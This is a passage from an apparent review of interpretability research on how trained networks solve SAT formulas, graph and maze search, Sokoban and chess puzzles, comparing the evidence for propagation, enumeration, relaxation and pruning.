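If x1 is false, the first two clauses require x4 to be both true and false. If x1 is true, x0 has to be false, so x2 and x3 both have to be true, which breaks the last clause. Two guesses are enough to show that the formula has no solution.

### Neurons that stand for assignments

The transformer instead groups the text into clauses in its first layer. The attention head at the second literal of each clause attends mostly to that clause's two literals, so the position comes to represent the whole clause. The second layer's heads collect these clauses at the last position, where the feedforward block evaluates them.

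Only 34 of this block's 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues found that each neuron's activation depends on *which* assignments satisfy the formula. Neuron 10, for example, is very active when the formula is satisfied by TFFFF, meaning x0 is true and the other four letters are false. Five letters have 2⁵ = 32 assignments, and each raises the average activation of at least one neuron. In the formula above, TFFFF breaks "x1, or x4", so an ideal TFFFF neuron would stay off. The ideal neurons for the other 31 assignments would also stay off, and the network would answer "unsatisfiable".

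A neuron can test a single assignment with simple arithmetic. It starts from a positive value and subtracts a large amount for each clause in the formula that the assignment violates, so it stays on only if the assignment satisfies every clause. The neurons in the trained network follow this rule imperfectly. For each of them, Palumbo and colleagues could find a formula that the neuron's assignment satisfies but that doesn't activate it enough.

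They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that bring a neuron's average activation above 0.5. For neuron 10, these are TFFFF, TFTFF and TTFFF. The other description is a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions that a program learns from examples. The questions are about which assignments satisfy the formula, and the answers predict whether the neuron's activation is above 0.5. The trees showed that some assignments turn a neuron off. For example, neuron 36 activates when TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not. Simply trying every assignment would not require this exception.

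The last step is close to a logical OR. Without these neurons the answer would always be "unsatisfiable", but a single neuron with an activation above 2 is enough to change it to "satisfiable". Several moderately active neurons can also change it together.

### How well the description fits

Palumbo and colleagues wrote the whole method as a three-step program (parse, evaluate, OR) and checked it with four tests, which they call axioms. Two tests translate the network's activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and compare them with the program's. The other two translate the program's symbols back into activations, put them into the network and see whether its answer changes. One test in each pair checks a step in isolation. The other runs the program from the beginning, so that errors can build up. With the decision trees, the error rates were:

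| Test | Parse | Evaluate | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and network differ, running from the start | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Program and network differ, this step only | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Answer changes, replacing every step so far | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Answer changes, replacing this step only | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

(Each figure is the upper end of a confidence interval. The parsing step made no errors at all on the test formulas, as long as the order of the two literals in a clause doesn't matter.)

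The 18.2% is better than it looks, because a formula counts as an error if the program gets even one of the 34 neurons wrong. With the simple lists, the figure is 30.9%.

The simple lists, however, do better than the trees on the final answer, changing it for only 0.29% of formulas. Together, the lists include all 32 assignments, so their OR is true exactly when the formula is satisfiable. No tree responds positively to TFTFF or TTTFT, so the trees miss some satisfiable formulas. But any correct SAT procedure would match the network's answers as well as the simple lists do, because the network is almost always correct. The evidence for enumeration therefore comes from the individual neurons, where the fit is less close.

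The replacement test also required the program to set each active neuron to 2, although any activation above 0.5 counted as active. Without this boost, replacing the evaluation step changed the answer for 24.9% of formulas when using the trees and 13.5% when using the lists. The network seems to add up graded evidence from overlapping neurons, which the yes/no description leaves out.

### Is it only because the problem is small?

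Even so, this is the clearest case of a trained network testing complete candidate solutions when it could have used propagation. Palumbo and colleagues point out that enumeration is feasible at this size. Ten letters would give 1,024 assignments, twice the number of neurons in the block, and twenty would give about a million. Wentworth had already agreed that generating candidates is fine for small problems, so the result doesn't contradict his argument.

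Depth may matter just as much. A layer can test all 32 assignments in parallel because none of the tests depends on another. Even the short argument above takes two rounds of propagation after the guess that x1 is true, plus a check for conflict, but this network has only one layer left after parsing the clauses. The task may also have favoured enumeration because it requires only a yes or no, which an OR provides directly.

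Palumbo and colleagues analysed a single network, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Training a deeper network on the same five-letter formulas would help. If that network still tried every assignment, the small number of assignments would be the more likely reason.

### NeuroSAT and its single bit

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT for formulas with far too many assignments to enumerate. NeuroSAT is a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node of a graph and sends messages along the links. The nodes are the formula's literals and clauses. In each iteration, every clause updates its vector using messages from its literals. Every literal then updates its vector using messages from the clauses that contain it and the vector of its opposite (for x1, "not x1"). NeuroSAT uses the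 same weights across the graph and in every iteration, so it can run on a formula of any size for as long as needed.

This wiring would suit propagation. If two literals of a three-literal clause were false, the clause could send the third a message that it has to be true. But the training did not require any deductions, since the only feedback was one bit per formula, whether it was satisfiable. After 26 iterations, NeuroSAT gives each literal a score, called a vote, and averages the votes to get its answer. As in some of Pan and colleagues' tests, the formulas came in pairs that differed in one literal and had opposite answers.

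On formulas with 40 variables and about 200 clauses, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time. When it correctly classifies a formula as satisfiable, the literals' votes are weakly negative for several iterations, a few turn positive, and then almost all of them suddenly become strongly positive and stop changing. By then the literals' vectors have formed two clusters. Selsam and colleagues tried both ways of setting one cluster to true and the other to false, and obtained a valid solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT had classified 73% of them as satisfiable, so it had found a solution in nearly all of those cases, although its training included no solutions.

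It can also search for longer than it did in training. On formulas with 200 letters, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in the usual number of iterations and 25% when given four times as many.

Before the sudden change, a two-dimensional projection of the vectors shows the literals that end up true mixed with those that end up false. If NeuroSAT were fixing one variable at a time, the two groups should separate gradually, though the projection might not show it. The change is as ambiguous as HRM's sudden finish on Sudoku. A conventional solver made over a hundred unit propagations per formula on average, and it also had to jump back almost ten times, so propagation alone would not have been enough for these formulas.

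### Different labels, different methods

When a formula is unsatisfiable, NeuroSAT keeps predicting so with low confidence, however long it runs. Selsam and colleagues then trained the same architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained a small planted contradiction, a group of three to nine clauses that can't all be true. One of these groups requires three pigeons to have a hole each when there are only two holes.

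This version, NeuroUNSAT, was right on every test formula and confident when it answered "unsatisfiable". In 98% of cases, the literals in the contradiction formed a separate cluster. The data contained only three kinds of contradiction, and Selsam and colleagues believe that NeuroUNSAT memorised them. They found no evidence of a general procedure for proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. If they are right, a researcher who saw only the cluster could mistake memorisation for conflict analysis.

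They also mention a version trained to predict, for each literal, whether any solution makes it true. The targets are exactly the formula's option sets. The network became quite accurate within a few iterations, with no sudden change, but it made errors in both directions. It sometimes ruled out an option that belonged to a solution, which valid propagation never does. The Lattice Deduction Transformer has a similar training target and makes the same kind of error. In both cases, training on exact option sets seems to have produced good estimates of those sets but not reliable deduction.

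### Satisfying a clause without deciding anything

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, compare NeuroSAT with a semidefinite relaxation. This method replaces each letter with an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and adds a further arrow, *t*, for "true". A letter is true if its arrow points the same way as *t* and false if it points the opposite way. The score for the clause "x, or y" is

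¼(3 + *t*·*x* + *t*·*y* − *x*·*y*)

where each dot product is 1 for arrows that point the same way, −1 for opposite arrows and 0 for arrows at right angles.

| Arrows | *t*·*x* | *t*·*y* | *x*·*y* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true, y false | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both false | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both undecided, at right angles to each other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both undecided, opposite each other | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

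The solver turns the arrows to raise the total score, then rounds each variable to true or false. In the last row of the table, the clause gets a full score before either variable has a value, because the arrows already encode that exactly one of the two is true. With the constraints x = y and y = z, three identical arrows at right angles to *t* satisfy both constraints without giving any variable a value. Keeping a separate set of options for each variable would lose these links between variables, but this relaxation keeps them. A researcher who finds such links in a network therefore can't assume that it stores pairs of values or complete solutions.

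To test the comparison, Hůla and colleagues trained a simplified NeuroSAT, ran it on several hundred formulas with two-literal clauses, and computed the relaxation's total score from the network's vectors after each iteration. The score rose as the network ran, but stayed below what a dedicated solver reached. This is weak evidence, because almost any method that ends in a solution would raise the score. Even propagation would, since each variable it sets can satisfy more clauses.

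The experiments with random starts are more informative. The same network often reached different solutions to the same formula when it started from different vectors. Running it from 32 starts instead of one raised the share of 40-letter formulas it solved from 80% to 89.1%. For Sudokus translated into SAT and already simplified by ordinary unit propagation, the share rose from 17.5% to 47%. Like HRM's gains from relabelled puzzles, these results count against pure propagation but not against propagation combined with guessing.

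If NeuroSAT does optimise a relaxation, it is probably not a standard one. Hůla and colleagues trained another version to optimise a relaxation score, and it classified about 73% of formulas correctly, compared with about 85% for normal training. Optimising the score directly, without a network, classified about 65% correctly.

### Belief propagation

Hůla and colleagues also compare NeuroSAT with belief propagation, which sends messages between letters and clauses to estimate how often each letter is true among all the solutions. The estimates are exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. If a letter is true in 90% of solutions, belief propagation favours "true", whereas constraint propagation has to leave both options open.

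A solver can turn the estimates into a solution by decimation, which means fixing the letters with the most certain estimates, simplifying the formula and starting again. Hůla and colleagues tried this with NeuroSAT. Across many formulas, the vectors of literals that end up true lie close to one average vector, and those of literals that end up false lie close to another. The researchers measured certainty by how close a vector was to either average. With 16 starts and one round of decimation, the network solved 94% of the 40-letter formulas.

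However, belief propagation alone solved only 42% of these formulas. Survey propagation, a related algorithm that adds a third value for "undecided", solved none of the 4,888 satisfiable graph problems on which Selsam and colleagues tested NeuroSAT. NeuroSAT solved 85% of them. It must be using a more effective method than either algorithm, but Hůla and colleagues say that its exact mechanism is still unknown.

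### Support compared with a forced value

In *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024), Shoham, Cohen and colleagues ran the original NeuroSAT on formulas with up to 2,000 letters and computed the principal components of its vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first two components account for about 98% of the variation. The sign of a literal's coordinate on the first component gives the literal's truth value, and the coordinate's distance from zero reflects the literal's *support*, the number of clauses that it alone satisfies.

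Support looks a lot like a forced value. Take the clause "x, or not y, or not z":

| x | y | z | Unit propagation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unset | True | True | x has to be true | Not defined until x has a value |
| True | True | True | Nothing to deduce | x supports the clause |
| True | False | True | Nothing to deduce | No letter supports it |
| False | True | True | Conflict | The clause is broken |

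The evidence is the same in the first two rows, since x is the only letter that can still satisfy the clause or the only one that does. But in unit propagation y and z are settled, so x follows from them, whereas with support all three values are provisional. Changing x would break the clause, but changing y afterwards would repair it, so support is only a reason to leave x alone. That reason gets stronger as x supports more clauses. If x supports five clauses and is wrong, up to five other letters may be wrong as well.

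The two quantities would need different detectors, because the forced-value neuron described earlier outputs 0 in the second row, where a neuron for support should be active. In a finished solution, though, support doesn't show which of the two methods was used. When a solver deduces a letter, the other literals in the clause that forced it are all false. If they are still false at the end, that letter supports the clause.

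### How NeuroSAT changes its values

The way the values change is better evidence against propagation. Shoham and colleagues could read a nearly complete assignment from the vectors after one iteration. This assignment gave each letter whichever value matched more of its appearances in the formula. All literals start with the same vector, so one exchange of messages can convey little more than how many clauses each literal appears in. Tens of letters then changed value in each iteration. From about the thirtieth iteration, fewer than two changed per iteration on average, nearly always letters with little or no support. A search that withdraws guesses also reverses values, but it would often unset several letters at once.

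Shoham and colleagues conclude that the later stage is a variant of WalkSAT, a local search algorithm that repeatedly picks a broken clause and changes one of its letters. When they altered WalkSAT to prefer letters with low support, it converged about 1.5 times faster. NeuroSAT was even faster, so their description is incomplete. They make no claim about what guides the first thirty iterations, when most of the changes happen.

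They did not test whether editing the support direction changes a letter, so it is unclear whether NeuroSAT uses that direction. The encoding was less accurate in runs that failed. Among letters that supported one clause, 76% had a first-component value in the expected range in successful runs, 60% in runs that ended near a solution and 43% in runs that ended far from one. But a run that is going badly for some other reason might also have noisier vectors.

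They also report that NeuroSAT identifies the *backbone*, the letters that have the same value in every solution. This would be an important finding, because a perfect pruner would leave each of these letters with one option. In the formulas that NeuroSAT solved, backbone letters were never in the range that indicates zero support, but this follows from the definition of the backbone. If a backbone letter supported no clause, changing it would give another solution, so the letter would not be in the backbone. NeuroSAT could therefore pass this test even if it did not identify the fixed letters before solving the formula.

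### Broken clauses and impossible formulas

If a network is optimising a relaxation, the number of broken clauses should fall as it runs. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla et al., 2025) reports this pattern in networks derived from NeuroSAT. A random assignment breaks about 21 clauses in one of the paper's 40-variable formulas. The network reduced that number very quickly in the first few iterations, then slowly and with occasional increases. It sometimes got stuck in a local minimum, as HRM seems to on at least one Sudoku. The fall is not surprising, because training had pushed the network towards assignments that break as few clauses as possible. It would be more informative in a network trained only on yes/no answers.

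Propagation should give a different curve. It leaves a letter unset until it can deduce a value, so no clause is broken before a conflict. But most ways of reading a network's answer force every letter to be true or false, so a propagating network would appear to break many clauses at first and fewer later, just like a relaxation. Researchers should therefore count only the clauses in which every letter has settled.

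A network can also leave fewer clauses unsatisfied on average and still solve fewer formulas. One of the networks, trained directly to satisfy clauses, left an average of 0.58 clauses unsatisfied in satisfiable formulas and solved 51.6% of them. A network with the same architecture, trained to predict solutions, left 0.80 unsatisfied and solved 68.8%.

Unlike DPLL, a relaxation cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. It can only stop at an assignment that still breaks at least one clause. In 95.6% of the unsatisfiable 40-letter formulas, the best network that Mojžíšek and colleagues tested for longer runs got down to one broken clause, the lowest number possible. A failed attempt at a satisfiable formula can end the same way, so the broken clause doesn't prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. They classify a formula as unsatisfiable whenever the network finds no solution, so every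 unsatisfiable formula counts as a correct answer. The network's accuracy of 89.5% is the average of that 100% and the 79% of satisfiable formulas it solved.

Mojžíšek and colleagues also added real unit propagation to one of their networks. They fixed the values the network was most confident about, let ordinary software deduce what followed, and went back to a stricter confidence threshold if this failed. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.2% on 40-letter formulas and from 73.4% to 83.7% on 100-letter ones. The software should have added little if the network had already drawn every consequence of its confident values. However, the combined system also had more attempts at each formula, which probably explains some of the improvement.

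## Planning in mazes, graphs and board games

In a maze or a board game, a network has to find a sequence of moves, rather than a set of values that fit together as in Sudoku and SAT. A move that looks fine now may fail because of a wall or an enemy piece several moves later. A network could deal with this by extending partial plans one step at a time, comparing several plans, or pruning, which means ruling out moves that can't belong to any good plan. Most of the networks that researchers have examined extend plans, and the clearest example of one that also prunes comes from the puzzle game Sokoban.

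### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, then the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with nothing below it. The network writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

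The network works backward from the goal toward the root. Because each node has only one parent, this avoids the choice of branches that a search from the root would face at every fork. The network's first layer stores both ends of each edge at a single position. In each later layer, the attention head at the latest position finds the parent of the node it has reached and copies it there, so the network can climb five levels in one pass.

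Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a kind of patching that swaps activations that should represent the same thing. If the head in layer 4 finds the node three levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. These swaps preserved almost all of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, and joins them together. Replacing these stored paths with ones from another tree had little or no effect on paths of up to five edges, but a large effect on longer ones.

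The climb resembles unit propagation because every step is forced. A path that ends at the goal has to pass through the goal's parent, and therefore through that node's parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows by construction that a single layer can make the same climb, as long as the network writes down each step. But neither network has to rule out the branches that lead elsewhere, because the climb never reaches them.

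Something closer to pruning happens in the last two layers of the network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, which help when the goal is too far away to reach by climbing. The heads there attend to every edge except those leading down from the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent:

| Node | Lowered as a child | Raised as a parent | Overall |
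|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children of its own | No | Yes | Higher |
| Child of the current node, a leaf | No | No | Unchanged |
| Node elsewhere, with children | Yes | Yes | Roughly unchanged |
| Leaf elsewhere | Yes | No | Lower |

At a fork between a leaf and a node with children, the network therefore gives the node with children a higher score. Rejecting the leaf is sound, because a leaf that isn't the goal can't lead to it. But the rule uses information from only one step ahead, so it can't distinguish between two children that both have children of their own. The network also doesn't eliminate the leaf, but only scores it lower than its sibling.

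Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Their early checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders, with some differences in where the network stores partial paths.

### Reachable sets that grow

When a node can have several parents, a search that works backward from the goal may have more than one node to step back to. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs of this kind in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). The edges are one-way and never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network has to output the next node on a path between them.

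The choice of training graphs strongly affected how well the networks performed. In random graphs, finding the right next node rarely takes more than one or two steps of search, and a network trained on them did badly when more steps were needed. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs that required short and long searches equally often and made simple shortcuts useless. A six-layer network trained on these was almost perfect on graphs with up to 41 nodes.

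They proposed that this network stores, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. Take a graph with the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5 and 5→6. If every node merged in the sets of all the nodes it had already reached, the sets would grow like this:

| Node | Direct links | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
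| 2 | 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the start is 1 and the goal is 4, one merge is enough to identify 2 as the next node. The distance covered can double with each layer, as in the shortcut for chains of single-premise rules and the construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*.

To test the idea, Saparov and colleagues changed the network's attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected its answer. They then used patching to find which parts of the input each important weight depended on. From this they reconstructed the merges for 2,000 graphs. In nearly all of them, an unbroken series of merges covered the path from start to goal. They did not find the algorithm when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than it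 needed.

The growing sets closely resemble propagation. Each addition is a valid deduction that the network never has to withdraw, the order of the merges doesn't change the final sets, and another merge leaves complete sets unchanged. If the variables are statements such as "4 is reachable from 1", this is unit propagation, because each addition rules out the value "false" for one variable.

However, the network doesn't eliminate any options for the next node, which is what it must predict. Node 5 is a wrong answer here, but the only sign of this is that its set doesn't include the goal. Before the sets are complete, the goal could also be missing because the network hasn't searched far enough. To rule out node 5, the network would need to detect that node 5's set had stopped growing.

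Adding information in an experiment would show the difference. An extra clue in a Sudoku can only reduce the options for a cell, whereas an extra edge from 6 to 4 would make 5 a correct answer too. A researcher who checked only that the stored sets change in one direction could mistake this growth for pruning.

The attention patterns could also mislead researchers. In some layers, a position attended strongly to every other position except one, but used the information from that one. This is another way to select a single node, although it looks like suppression of that node.

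Networks didn't reliably learn this method on larger graphs. With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, bigger networks didn't clearly need less training. Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but it still had difficulty with larger graphs.

### Filling in dead ends

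One way to solve a maze on paper is to shade in every dead end, then shade in any square that has become a dead end, and continue until nothing changes. This is constraint propagation. Each open square has two options, "on the path" and "off the path". A square on the path needs two neighbours on the path, unless it is the start or the finish. A dead end has only one open neighbour, which rules out "on the path". In a maze without loops, the remaining unshaded squares form the solution.

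The best candidate for a network that does this is DT-Net, a recurrent maze solver introduced in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). It takes a picture of a maze and produces a picture of the path. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that DT-Net, trained on 9×9 mazes, solved every 99×99 maze tested when run for 3,000 iterations.

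Mazes with loops are better for testing how DT-Net works, because every correct solver gives the same answer on a maze without loops. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never removes the loop and leaves too many squares in its answer. DT-Net makes the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its answer was identical to that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

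The shared errors are good evidence of dead-end filling, since a network that searched for routes would have no obvious reason to leave whole loops in its answer. The best test would be mazes with a loop connected to the route by a single corridor. No sensible route uses such a loop, but dead-end filling would keep both it and the corridor.

But another of Knutson and colleagues' tests counts against the idea that DT-Net fills dead ends. In all of its training mazes, the start was a dead end. When they let the start have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would solve these mazes too. The failures had no clear pattern. Sometimes one or two pixels were wrong, and sometimes large parts of the path were missing. DT-Net may have learned a version of dead-end filling that depends on how the start looks, or a different procedure that usually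 gives the same result.

These comparisons use only the network's outputs, so they don't show that it eliminates squares internally. Knutson and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and others with some evidence that DT-Net's intermediate steps also match dead-end filling. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes pictures of another recurrent maze solver's hidden state, which seems to settle at the dead ends first and near the player last, as it would under dead-end filling. The pictures show when each part of the state stops changing, but that isn't enough to tell whether it represents "off the path".

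DT-Net's hidden state can also keep changing after propagation is finished. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* reported that its models settle into a fixed point, but when Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for more than 3,000 iterations, its state usually kept alternating between two points. This happened in 79 of 100 mazes at size 9×9 and in all 100 at 39×39. The answers were still correct. A researcher should therefore check whether the options decoded from the state have stopped changing, since the state itself may never settle.

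Networks retrained on mazes with loops were much less similar to dead-end filling. Even a few loops in the training mazes greatly improved accuracy on mazes with loops, but Knutson and colleagues could not match the retrained networks to any algorithm. These networks were also worse at solving mazes larger than the ones in training.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Most interpretability work on Sokoban concerns DRC, a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. DRC learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or built-in planning procedure.

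In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which DRC would next push a box off it and the direction from which the player would next step onto it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Probes trained on DRC's activations at a single square did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so DRC seems to represent its future moves at the squares where they will happen.

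The decoded plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, DRC first plans a blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the plans became more accurate as DRC kept computing.

They then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited DRC's activations so that it would prefer the long one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the move that leads into it. The intervention counted as a success if DRC solved the level by the long route:

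| Layer edited | Player's route | Same, with random directions | Box's route | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that DRC acts on the plans the probes detect. It is weaker evidence that DRC rules out moves, because the probes learned the label "never" from squares that DRC didn't go on to use. Some of those squares may have been on routes it considered and rejected, but most were probably never part of any plan. The success rates also come from blocking one route and promoting another at the same time, so they don't show the effect of blocking alone.

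### A signal that runs back from a wall

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that does rule out moves in the weights of another DRC network. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that matches the board. In many channels, the activation at a square represents one planned move. For example, a high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels, and they make up 59 of the network's 96 channels. Erasing what they had stored from earlier moves cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

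Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend these paths one square at a time. Some extend a path forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. The kernels that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations in the path channels. These stop the path from growing, and the kernels then carry the negative values back along the squares the path has already covered. In one 20×20 level, the network planned backwards from the target and reached a square where the path could go straight on or turn. The path went straight on, turned later at a wall, and ran into a second wall. The negative values spread back from there and weakened the original choice, so the other direction, which led to the box, could take over. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the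 activations at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

They repeated this test on 512 levels. They picked moments when a planned step lost more than half its activation just after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative, and made that negative value positive. If the negative value had caused the fall, the planned step should now survive. It did in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels.

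This is the closest match to propagation among these planning networks. In arc consistency, deleting one value can remove the last support of another. Here, a push is useful only if the box can continue from the next square. When the next step fails, the step before it loses its support, and the failure moves back along the path. The network can reject these steps before it finishes the plan.

The match is inexact because a solver keeps an option as long as one support remains, whereas DRC adds up positive and negative signals of different strengths. A strong negative signal could presumably suppress a step that still had another way forward, and a weak one could fade before it reached the bad choice. Whether DRC solves a level can therefore depend on signal strength, which would not affect a logical deduction. The original network failed on a 40×40 version of the level above because its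 paths faded with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of the recurrent weights by 1.2, the network solved the level. With a factor of 1.4, it got stuck on a wrong path and could not backtrack.

The mechanism also does less than conflict analysis. It weakens the steps that led to the wall, but the experiments provide no evidence that the network records which combination of choices caused the failure. Suppressed steps can also become active again because the network keeps updating the same channels as the boxes move.

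### How one plan beats another

Two good routes can start from the same square, with no wall blocking either. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small lead quickly grows until only one direction is active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and deleted the weights through which two of the directions compete. Both routes then stayed active.

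The winning plan can be the worse one. In another level, researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network took the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it took the shorter. The network seems to settle on whichever path connects first and most strongly, rather than calculating and comparing their lengths. It usually finds short routes because they take less time to build.

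A planned step can therefore lose its activation because it leads into a wall or because it lost to a competing plan. Only the wall shows that the step can't work. The losing plan may still be good, so a solver that discarded it would be guessing. Competition between plans probably explains much of the gap between 85.1% and 48.9%, because it takes place only in the short-term channels. A researcher who measured only the falling activations would count both cases as pruning.

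Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more separately trained networks, and the same kind of competition in most of them. They did not repeat the wall experiment in this comparison. They also list behaviour they can't explain, such as how the network switches between boxes and why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

### Future moves in a chess network

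Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The interpretability studies use only the network that suggests moves, a 15-layer transformer with one token position for each square of the board. This network plays well even without the search, when any planning has to happen in a single pass through the network.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed evidence that the chess network Leela plans. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and studied the best line of play in each. They count each side's turn as a move, so the third move is Leela's second. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the original best first move no longer worked, then patched activations from that board into the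 run on the original board, one square at a time.

Patching the square where a piece would land on the third move, in layer 10, reduced the odds of the correct first move enough that a probability of 50% would fall to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the first move's landing square. One attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. A probe could identify the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

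This shows that Leela represents a specific future move and uses it to choose the current one. It is evidence that Leela extends a plan, but Jenner and colleagues note that they did not test whether it compares different lines. The opponent's reply had surprisingly little effect, although chess players usually rule out a move by finding a strong reply to it. The researchers suggest that the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

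Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed longer lines and found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also collected 609 positions with two good lines, A and B, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. So Leela can represent future moves from more than one line in the same forward pass.

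It is harder to say whether Leela compares the lines. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that weakens B makes A more likely, even if the network evaluates each line separately. Cruz found that the main look-ahead head handled the two lines independently when both had the pattern of moves it responds to. This looks more like two plans developed in parallel than one plan eliminating the other. Both lines were good, so the experiment couldn't show how Leela rejects a bad one.

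### Do the bad moves drop out?

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the logit lens to Leela to read off the moves it would prefer after each layer. If Leela ruled out moves one after another, its probabilities should become concentrated on fewer and fewer moves, so their entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, should fall. The entropy stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, while the ranking of the moves changed considerably.

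In one puzzle, for example, Leela first favored queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. Through the middle layers, the ranking of the moves was almost unrelated to the final one. This is evidence against gradual pruning of the moves Leela can play next. It doesn't rule out pruning of later moves in a line, because the lens translates everything into immediate moves. Leela could prune a continuation three moves ahead without favoring fewer immediate moves.

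The lens also revealed thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network still represented the future moves, and they still affected the output, though somewhat less. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, and 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

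In the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is legal and the opponent has no strong reply to it, yet it drops from first place late in the computation. An option that the network had ruled out would show a similar drop. In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose.

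## Experiments that tell the algorithms apart

When a move drops down Leela's ranking, the network may have ruled it out, or its later layers may just rank safer moves higher. Many results from the Sudoku, SAT and maze networks are ambiguous in the same way, because two or more methods would produce them. To tell the methods apart, researchers need measurements that would come out differently depending on the method.

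### Four explanations of one solved puzzle

Suppose a network has solved a SAT formula. It could have used propagation, enumeration, relaxation or one-shot prediction:

| Measurement | Propagation | Enumeration | Relaxation | One-shot prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State halfway through | Some letters settled, the rest open | Complete candidate solutions | In-between values | Rough likelihoods for every letter |
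| What makes a formula hard | Long chains of deductions | Many assignments to test or solutions to list | Dead ends that no small change improves | Being unlike the training formulas |
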